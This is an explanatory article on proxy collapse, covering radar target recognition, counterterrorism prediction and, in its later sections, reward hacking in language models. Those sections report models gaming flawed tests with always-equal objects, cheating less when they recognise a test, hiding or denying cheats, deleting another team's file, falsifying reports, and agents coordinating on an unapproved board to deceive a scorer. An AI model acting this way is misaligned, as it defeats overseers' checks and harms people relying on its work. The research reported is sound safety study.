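φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution in eight networks with test accuracy between 93% and 98%. The network with the highest test accuracy relied on clutter the most, at 50% compared with 27% for the vehicle, so test accuracy did not reveal this reliance on clutter.

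This is partly because the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the clutter's varied between vehicle types in the same way in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues brightened or dimmed the clutter to remove this pattern, the clutter's contribution fell. Large networks still relied on the clutter, probably because they had also learned its texture. The exact percentages depend on the method, since an image that is partly noise is unlike anything in the training data.

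*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) used a simpler method, training separate networks on whole images, on images with a square over the vehicle blanked out, and on images with everything outside such a square blanked out. The study also covered ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types. Its creators had contrasted its five scenes with MSTAR's single grass field. The table shows test accuracy. For the last column, the networks were trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones.

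| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Surroundings only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle square only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR test without vehicles, the network received only a 16-pixel-wide frame from the edge of each image and still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time. This shows that the surroundings contain enough information to identify most vehicles, but a network given the whole image might not use it. Shaya cites more direct evidence from an earlier experiment, in which removing the clutter from the images given to an already trained network cut its accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it scored when the vehicle was hidden.

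On the new scenes, a network trained on whole images scored 22.8%, eight percentage points less than one trained on images with most of the surroundings removed. The whole-image network had learned something about the background that led it to wrong answers elsewhere.

However, the background may not be the main reason for the fall. The network that saw only the vehicle square also dropped, from 94.7% on held-out images of its training scenes to 30.8% on new ones. Some of that drop could still come from the surroundings, because the square was 80 pixels wide and the typical box around a vehicle was only 45, leaving about two thirds of the square outside the box. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) similarly found that cropping images reduces reliance on clutter without eliminating it.

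Radar recognition passes all three checks for proxy collapse. Researchers know the true vehicle types, the blanking experiments show that networks use the background, and the whole-image network did worse than a stated alternative on new scenes. These are research networks, so the results do not show how deployed military systems behave. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, describes real-world application as still limited despite strong benchmark results.

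Newer models still have this problem. Shaya compared SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, with one pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two did about equally well on whole images from familiar scenes, but SARATR-X did four to six points better when the vehicle was missing. This is the opposite of what people might expect if radar pretraining made a network rely more on the vehicle. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts of radar images during pretraining helped SARATR-X model terrain well, but did not test this. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) also reports that current models tend to focus on clutter, and proposes a way to separate it from the vehicle.

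### How the viewing angle can mislead

The radar's angle can also become a shortcut feature. Shaya trained networks on images taken from some angles above the ground and tested them at others, keeping the amount of training data fixed. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. This drop alone does not suggest a shortcut, because a vehicle looks different from different angles.

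A second experiment does suggest one. A military image library may contain most vehicles from a given angle but lack a few. To imitate this, Shaya trained a network on images of all 40 vehicles at 15° but only 30 of them at 60°. It identified the other 10 at 60° only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% for a network trained on no images from 60°.

Adding correct, relevant images of other vehicles had made the network worse at recognising the missing ones. It assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 vehicles it had seen at 60°. According to Shaya, the network had learned to treat the look of a 60° image as evidence for those 30 vehicles. Every 60° image in its training data did show one of them, but the angle of a radar has no bearing on which vehicle is below it. Someone who tested only the 30 familiar vehicles would have measured 68.6% accuracy and might have thought the system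 ready for use at that angle.

### The network that learned the weather

In a much older story about the same problem with backgrounds, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It works perfectly on the researchers' photographs, then fails on new ones. Someone notices that the photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

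The story has no confirmed source. The writer Gwern collected dozens of versions for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that they contradict one another. In some, the tanks appear on sunny days instead of cloudy ones. In others, the network learned the time of day, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. One version involves American and Russian tanks, and another involves real tanks and wooden cut-outs. The earliest versions Gwern found date from the early 1990s, although the story is usually set decades earlier.

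In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither the published paper nor Kanal's recollections mention a failure, and the team's preliminary work included a step that removed overall brightness from the images, which would have made it difficult for the system to rely on brightness instead of the tanks. Gwern thinks the legend probably began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference whether such a network might be detecting the weather. If so, people who repeated the story turned his reasonable question into a reported result.

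The story of a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which Li and colleagues cite, has also changed in the retelling. The network existed, but Gwern points out that its creators deliberately trained it to be bad, to see whether people would notice. Gwern accepts that biased datasets are a real problem but thinks the tank story exaggerates it. The MSTAR experiments are a better example, because researchers can repeat them.

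### The Air Force's missile detector

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program estimated its own accuracy at 90% but was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

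Simpson blamed "the wrong training data", which is a reasonable description of distribution shift. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear from the account which of them caused the failure. The angle is a plausible cause, since a 45° change reduced accuracy to 26% on average in Shaya's experiments, though those used a different task with 40 possible answers.

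This case passes the first check for proxy collapse, assuming that the Air Force knew where the missiles were. It also passes the third if the failure is compared with the program's good results under the original conditions. No public information shows whether it passes the second. A program that had learned real features of missiles seen from the side could still fail when they were seen from above. The Air Force would have had to vary the background, the angle and the number of missiles separately to find out whether the program relied on a shortcut.

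The overconfidence also matters because an operator might use a program's confidence as a proxy for accuracy when deciding which detections to check. Confidence was a nearly useless proxy here because it stayed high when accuracy fell.

Poor conditions can also lower accuracy even when a model has not learned a shortcut. Maven is the US military's system for finding objects in surveillance images. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Bad visibility hides the object, so these figures are not evidence of proxy collapse.

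### Predicting who will become a terrorist

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies considered searching large databases for people whose travel, purchases or phone calls resembled those of terrorists. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argue that this cannot work. Models that predict shopping learn from millions of past purchases, and models of credit card fraud from thousands of known cases a year. Yet even well-funded direct marketing is wrong about more than 90% of the people it selects. Major terrorist attacks, by contrast, happen once every few years and differ from one another, so a model has no reliable pattern to learn.

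One alternative is to search for unusual behaviour, which then becomes the proxy for planning an attack. Jonas and Harper point out that terrorists could defeat such a system by behaving as normally as possible, in which case it might do worse than a random search. This would be adversarial proxy collapse in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, but Jonas and Harper give only an argument, with no measurements.

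The main example is a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, made just after the September 11 attacks. Asher searched for people with characteristics that might suggest links to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion, and eventually named 1,200 people as the biggest threats, including five of the 19 hijackers.

More than 99% of the list was therefore wrong. Asher's method still seems to have narrowed the search enormously, since a random list of 1,200 Americans would almost certainly have contained none of the hijackers. But Asher already knew what kind of people had carried out the attack. Features chosen to fit those hijackers would naturally find some of them, so finding them is weak evidence that the same features would find the next group. A fair test would have required making the list before an attack.

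Jonas and Harper favour starting with known suspects and following their connections. By August 2001, the US government knew that two of the future hijackers had links to al-Qaeda and might be in the country. One was listed in the San Diego phone book, and several of the hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers or credit cards. This approach does not need a statistical profile of terrorists, but it helps only when there is already a suspect.

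Taipale (2007) disagreed with the critics about prediction, telling a US Senate committee that counterterrorism needs predictive tools and that suitable technology and oversight could protect privacy. But an expert committee that included a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sided with the critics on scanning the general population. It concluded that automatically finding the digital tracks of terrorists is not possible (Reason, 2009).

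### What the SKYNET documents show

SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme, analysed mobile phone records from Pakistan. Slides leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and published in 2015 describe a model that looked for al-Qaeda couriers using features such as travel patterns and swapping SIM cards.

According to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), the NSA trained the model on 100,000 random people and seven known terrorists, then tested whether it could identify one of the seven. The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) gives the slides' false-alarm rates as 0.008% in some tests and 0.18% in others. Among 55 million phone users, those rates would produce about 4,400 and 99,000 false alarms.

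Patrick Ball, a data scientist who examined the slides, objected that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model. He added that if the NSA had used the same records to train and test the model, its estimate of the model's performance was meaningless. The slides do not show whether it did. Even a test on separate records would be imprecise with only seven cases, because a model that found all seven could still have a true detection rate as low as about 59% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval).

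One slide shows that, among phone users who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest score went to a phone that probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A journalist who covers militants may travel and make calls much as a courier does. If that is why the phone scored so highly, the model was tracking the proxy in a case where it differed from the target. This single error doesn't establish how often that happened.

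The most serious accusation, that SKYNET may have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people, is an inference. Grothoff and Porup (2016), in *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, connect the slides to a remark by a former director of the NSA and CIA that "we kill people based on metadata". Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* adds that American drone strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people since 2004 and that many may have been innocent. The remark concerns American practice in general and the death toll covers all strikes, so neither shows that SKYNET's scores selected anyone for a strike. Nextgov described the programme's purpose as unclear, and Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins, writing in the *Guardian*, challenged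 the press accounts.

The documents show that the NSA built a model from very few confirmed cases and reported error rates that would still produce thousands of false alarms if applied to a whole country. This isn't enough to establish proxy collapse, because nobody has published how many of the people the model flagged were couriers or what the agency did with the list.

### Forecasting conflict from news reports

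Governments and aid agencies also want to know where violence will break out next. Nobody keeps a complete record of attacks, so many forecasting models learn from databases that researchers compile largely from news reports. These models are therefore trained to predict reported violence as a stand-in for actual violence.

Suppose two districts each suffer 100 attacks a year. Reporters cover 80 of them in the first district, which has good roads and phone service, but only 30 in the second. A model that perfectly predicts reported attacks will rank the first district as far more violent. If a phone company then connects the second district and reports rise from 30 to 80, the data will show a sudden escalation although the number of attacks hasn't changed. If an armed group drives out the reporters instead, the data will show less violence even though the district has become more dangerous.

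Adding the number of reporters in each district as a feature could make the forecasts worse, just as adding neighbourhood can when the label is arrests. The model would probably predict more danger where there are more reporters.

Testing the forecasts against later news reports would not reveal these problems. That would require a separate record, such as hospital admissions or a peacekeeping force's logs, though these also have gaps. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Data, AI, and the Future of U.S. Counterterrorism* calls on the US government to reinvest in core terrorism data, which would help with such checks. There is good reason to suspect label bias in conflict forecasts, but without such a comparison, proxy collapse has not been demonstrated.

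### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN revealed that the US military had almost boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. The intelligence report, which circulated that spring during the war with Iran, described the ship as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

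*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, gives the fullest summary of CNN's account outside CNN. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo list, then used AI to write up the findings. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the mistake. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

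Feng writes that the chatbot misidentified the cargo, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistake to the analyst. All of this comes from four anonymous sources.

Several errors would fit these facts. The chatbot might have invented a detail or misread an ambiguous item on the cargo list. The intercepts might have been misleading before any software processed them. The analyst might have suspected a weapons shipment from the start and asked a leading question. Whatever the mistake, people may have failed to catch it because they trusted the tool. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and sometimes followed answers they knew to be wrong.

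Proxy collapse is another possibility. If the chatbot's training had rewarded answers that sound confident or agree with the user, it might have produced a convincing report rather than a correct one. But the model's identity, its training, the analyst's questions and the chatbot's answers are not public. The case passes the first check, because the review compared the report with better evidence about the cargo, but not the second, because no public evidence shows that the chatbot was tracking a proxy.

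Investigators with access to the records could test this by giving the same chatbot the same material several times, changing only whether the question hints at nuclear weapons. If the chatbot's answer about the cargo changed to match the hint, that would suggest the model had been trained to please its users. If it made the same mistake every time, it would be more likely to have misread the cargo list.

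## Do language models trained on rewards fail in the same way?

Language models trained on rewards can fail in the same way. In one experiment, most of the programs a model wrote ended up satisfying only the proxy. Such models can also interfere with the process that scores them, unlike models that predict medical spending or mortgage defaults.

The classic example is the boat-racing agent mentioned earlier, which OpenAI trained in 2016. Its game, CoastRunners, awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for completing it. The agent circled a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and scored about 20% higher than human players on average without finishing the race.

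A language model's reward usually comes from a reward model fitted to human preferences, from another AI's judgement, or from an automatic check such as a software test.

### What each reward stands in for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the kind of reward model described earlier, trained on people's comparisons of answers. Researchers usually model the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))), where a and b are the reward model's scores for the two answers. An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher should win 95%. The score is a proxy for people's preferences, which are themselves a proxy for the quality of the answer.

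The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that this single number has to combine many things people care about. Training can then favour easily learned features that tended to win approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting.

The second method replaces the human judges with a language model, which is cheaper. Its verdict is a proxy for human judgement, so any blind spots and biases of the judge become part of the reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives a small example. The researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it according to how many points it shared with human critiques. The model learned to write far too many critiques. Its training reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse.

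The researchers then tried a score that also penalises irrelevant points. Late in a long training run, the model began repeating identical critiques. The reward for its critiques rose while the reward for reaching the right outcome fell, so the researchers added an instruction to check for repetition before scoring.

Automatic checks, which run a program's tests or compare a final answer with the correct one, are a proxy for work done properly. A correct final answer earns the same reward whether the model worked it out or guessed it and made up the reasoning. Yet according to Wang and colleagues, people often assume that such checks resist reward hacking because they are objective. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that developers have begun to encounter reward hacking as they use reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development.

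### Different behaviour with the same score

Wang and colleagues propose that all three kinds of reward fail for the same reason, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Let z stand for everything that matters about an answer, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. The target depends on all of z, but the reward is C(z), a compressed version that gives some very different answers the same score.

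Suppose a model must write a program that sorts a list, and a test checks whether the program's output equals the sorted list. The model could write a program that sorts the list, or one that returns an object defined to be equal to anything. Both programs pass, so the reward doesn't favour the first, and the second may be easier to find.

The hypothesis combines this loss of information with optimisation pressure, which pushes the model towards answers that exploit the gap between the signal and the real objective, and repeated retraining, which can leave the model and its evaluator with shared blind spots. Wang and colleagues expect models to start by exploiting surface features, such as length and flattery. As models become more capable, they expect them to fake their reasoning, then exploit weaknesses in the judge, and finally tamper with tests, logs or tools.

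The hypothesis describes many failures well, but it does not predict which rewards will fail. Every practical reward leaves something out, but optimising it can still help, as it did at first in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. Wang and colleagues go too far when they call reward hacking the "inevitable consequence" of optimising with limited information. They also list goal misgeneralisation as a related name for reward hacking, although the agent that ran past the coin had a correct reward.

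### Learning the gap before exploiting it

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for what a model learns before it starts cheating often. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, on competition programming problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, but the tests were incomplete and had three known loopholes, including the equal-to-anything trick. A complete set of tests, not used in the reward, measured the target.

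The model's score on the flawed tests rose to 0.86. Its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around training step 100, then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of its programs were hacks, meaning they scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones. This proxy collapse is unusually clear because the two sets of tests show where the model followed the proxy and how far the target fell.

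Beigi and colleagues use the name PRIME, from the initials of their title, for a combination of three abilities:

- **Correctness self-assessment:** judging whether a program really solves the task.
- **Proxy recognition:** predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it.
- **Exploit reasoning:** identifying a loophole that would let a wrong program pass.

They measured these abilities by examining the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems, asking it direct questions about a fixed set of programs, and looking for corresponding patterns in its internal activity. Two other language models scored the written evidence from 0 to 5, and their averaged judgements matched human ones on 92% of the examples that people checked.

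On the direct questions, the three abilities crossed a set threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. About a third of the loophole knowledge revealed by the direct questions did not appear in the model's own reasoning.

To forecast hacking, the researchers calculated a PRIME score, the share of known hacks for which the model showed strong evidence of all three abilities. The score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. They chose that threshold to describe the results, but the score also passed nearby values before sustained hacking began.

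The table shows the average hack rate 20 steps later, based on 200 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before sustained hacking began.

| Current hack rate | Low PRIME score | Medium PRIME score | High PRIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that rarely cheated but had a high PRIME score later cheated more than checkpoints that already cheated fairly often but had a low score. Ranking them by current hack rate alone would have put them in the wrong order.

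Correcting the reward nearly stopped the cheating but did not remove the model's knowledge of how to cheat. At about step 180, the researchers switched one copy of the model to the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its PRIME score barely changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. When they instead closed only two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the remaining one.

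The finding that knowledge comes first applies to frequent cheating, not to the first cheat. In one example, the model was already using the equal-to-anything trick at step 40, but its reasoning described the trick as a correct solution. By step 140, its reasoning stated that the program didn't solve the problem but would still pass the tests. The model may therefore have found the trick by chance and learned later what was wrong with it.

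The forecasts also relied on a collection of known hacks, which a developer could use to fix the tests. The method would therefore be most valuable if it could warn of undiscovered loopholes, but the experiment did not test whether it could.

Some evidence suggests that the abilities help cause hacking. Removing the matching patterns from the model's internal activity lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while its accuracy on coding tasks with no mention of an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. But the model also produced more ordinary failures on the flawed tests.

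Other models may behave differently. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce the behaviour with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, which was harder than the researchers expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another, whereas OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models do this much more readily.

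### Models that follow their grader

A model can also behave well because it has learned what its grader rewards. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested for this in July 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as basing behaviour on what the model believes its grader rewards. The grader could be a reward model in training, a test's scorer, or a monitor that watches the model in use.

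In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Such reasoning is a poor basis for measurement, because a model can follow its grader's preferences without writing about them. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model had learned about the grader and observed whether its behaviour changed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and a rival authority that prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The rival authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation.

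If f is the feature under test, here the use of list comprehensions, then:

Grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

In both cases, the rival authority's preference is the opposite of the grader's. If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points. A model that followed the rival authority would have a negative gap.

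The rival matters because a model told only about the grader might use comprehensions for reasons other than the grader's preference. It might infer that users like them too, or the documents might have made them more familiar.

Højmark and colleagues ran the test on several checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run meant to improve its capabilities. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. The gap stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

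They then tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish the job without the tool. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. What the model had learned about the grader had little effect on the early checkpoint's honesty but a large effect on the late checkpoint's.

The researchers tested the measure on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. That version had an average gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Three other models had each been trained to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each showed the largest gap in favour of the authority it had been trained to flatter.

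Counts of visible cheating can't show whether a model is reward-seeking. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without representing its grader, while a reward-seeking model might never cheat. Two models could keep their promises in every test, yet only one might start breaking them if it learned that the grader now rewarded finishing the task. A good score on a safety test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model is reward-seeking.

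The o3 checkpoints had not received safety training, so the results do not show how the released model behaves, and newer models may differ. Most of the measurements concern harmless choices of coding style. The grader gap doesn't show why a model follows its grader, since the definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The study is good evidence that a model can follow the proxy where it differs from the target, but it does not measure whether users got worse results.

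### Retraining the reward model

Developers often update a reward model during training, using new comparisons of the language model's latest answers. This should correct the reward model's mistakes, since the comparisons include answers it overrates. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) that it can also create a feedback loop. The language model exploits a flaw in the reward model, its poor but high-scoring answers become the next training data, and the updated reward model reinforces the error. They call this "alignment collapse".

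Standard training increases the current reward and ignores how today's answers will change tomorrow's reward model. Gauthier and colleagues show that a language model trained to take this into account would maximise a different quantity:

effective reward = r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩

Here r(x, y) is the current score of answer y to prompt x. I(x, y) is how the reward model's parameters would change if that answer had slightly more weight in its training data, and g is the direction of parameter change that raises the average reward. The second term is positive if giving the answer more weight would raise the average reward and negative if it would lower it.

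Calculating that term exactly is impractical for large models, so they simplify it to −(r − U) × s, where r is the answer's score, U is its true value, and s measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters. Suppose s is 1, answer A scores 8 but is worth 5, and answer B scores 7 and is worth 7. Standard training favours A, but the correction lowers A's score to 5 and leaves B's at 7, so training then favours B.

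This version needs U, which the reward model is supposed to estimate. A second version avoids needing U by estimating the error from how much the reward model's scores changed in its latest update. Both versions depend on accurate comparisons. If an answer fools the people or the AI making the comparisons, retraining will raise its score, and the correction will favour it.

In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, standard training moved towards the best output and then drifted away, while the corrected method reached it. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true value, and a larger reward model could substantially improve standard training. Retraining therefore risks this loop only under certain conditions.

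The test on a language model was small. It used Llama-3.2-1B, with a second copy supplying the preferences in place of people. Another AI then compared answers to 817 questions designed to test truthfulness. Excluding ties, the version that used the true preferences beat standard training in 63% of comparisons, and the more practical version won 55%. Almost half of the more practical version's comparisons were ties. These results suggest that the correction helps, but they do not show that standard training made the model worse than it was at the start.

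### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, Cawley reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, and asked whether this was the end of reward hacking. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan.

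Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it.

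| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures mainly compare companies at one time, but they also suggest improvement within model families. Claude Opus's score fell from 14.1% in version 5 to 4.1% in version 5.5. The estimates are imprecise, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Because the score is an average over 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%.

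Results also vary greatly between tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates between 0% and 13.9% among 13 earlier models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of attempts on an early set of coding tasks. The 80% and 4% rates come from different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't establish a large improvement.

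A small study of Fable 5.2 supports both the optimistic and the pessimistic readings of the new figures. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used tasks that included a tempting shortcut as a trap. On a set of these tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two models tied in Gray Swan's tests. On one trap, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, down from 57% for Fable 5.1.

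But when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 cheats less when it recognises a test, its test scores will understate how often it cheats in ordinary use. The extra line might also have worked as a reminder to behave well. peralice calls the results very tentative, and this comparison covers only one trap.

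Some of the remaining cheating was easy to miss. The numbers Fable 5.2 gave when describing its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the differences mattered. peralice at first thought that the automatic graders had wrongly accused it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar problem from July, when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that measurements of reward hacking usually depend on human inspection or AI judges, and that both can be unreliable.

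Low rates of cheating in single agents may also not carry over to groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated themselves. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate of cheating was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others.

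The newest models seem to cheat less in the ways that standard tests detect, and the drop from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 on the same trap is hard to explain by a change in the test. The evidence that the underlying failure has shrunk is much weaker. In the PRIME experiment, a better reward cut hacking to 3% but left the model ready to resume it, so a low rate can occur whether or not the underlying failure has shrunk. Measuring the grader gap in successive released models would be more informative than another count of cheating.

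### Acting on the scorer

A predictive model and a language model can both follow a proxy because training rewarded it. The algorithm that ranked patients by future spending and the language model that returned an object that compares as equal to anything both did well on the measures their developers used, and neither needed any intention to deceive.

The spending algorithm, however, could only output a number and could not alter the bills that served as its labels. A predictive model sometimes influences its own labels through the people who act on its output. For example, a sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order a test. An agent with access to files and software can take such steps itself. One loophole in the PRIME experiment used a file that controls how the tests run.

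The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is an extreme example of this failure. OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have been isolated. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the agents communicated and worked together before the attack. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

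This makes proxy collapse harder to establish in agents. The first check requires a measure of the target that is independent of the proxy. A blood test or a repayment record is usually enough for a predictive model, but with an agent, the measure must also be kept where the agent can't access it. Otherwise, a good result may only show that the agent has changed the measure.

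## How can proxy collapse be detected and reduced?

People use a proxy because the real objective is hard to measure. When a proxy score rises, the model may be improving on the real objective or just getting better at exploiting the proxy, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Detecting proxy collapse therefore requires information from outside the proxy. Most remedies also require such information, because someone has to decide how strongly to apply them.

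### Ways to detect proxy collapse

The most direct test is to measure the target on a random sample of the model's outputs. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real fall), detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 40% takes about 40 checked answers from each version of the model. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% takes about 1,400 from each version, or about 115 hours of work for each version if a person can check one answer in five minutes. A small sample can therefore reveal a severe collapse but will often miss its early stages.

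Engineers can also use such a sample to adjust a system. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) pools several models and chooses their weights by estimating the true reward on a small number of prompts. Engineers need a new sample to test the result, since the weights may be overfitted to the first one.

When human checking is too expensive, other AI models can act as judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes models trained against one AI grader, which scored answers using a list of criteria. A panel of three leading models then checked the results. On medical and scientific questions, training against weak graders produced large gains in their scores that the panel did not confirm, and the models exploited the graders more as training went on. Some graders gave credit for criteria that an answer only partly met. In other cases the list was at fault, because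 even strong graders using it preferred answers that judges without it rated worse overall. But the panel is also a proxy, and it could miss the same flaws as the grader.

External validation tests a model on data from other places or times, as researchers did with X-rays from other hospitals. Tests for language models often lack this separation. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared models trained on a benchmark's training questions with models trained on its test questions. The results were nearly the same, so these benchmarks can no longer distinguish better methods from worse ones. Methods with strong benchmark scores performed poorly when the researchers changed the kind of question, its difficulty or the facts it assumed.

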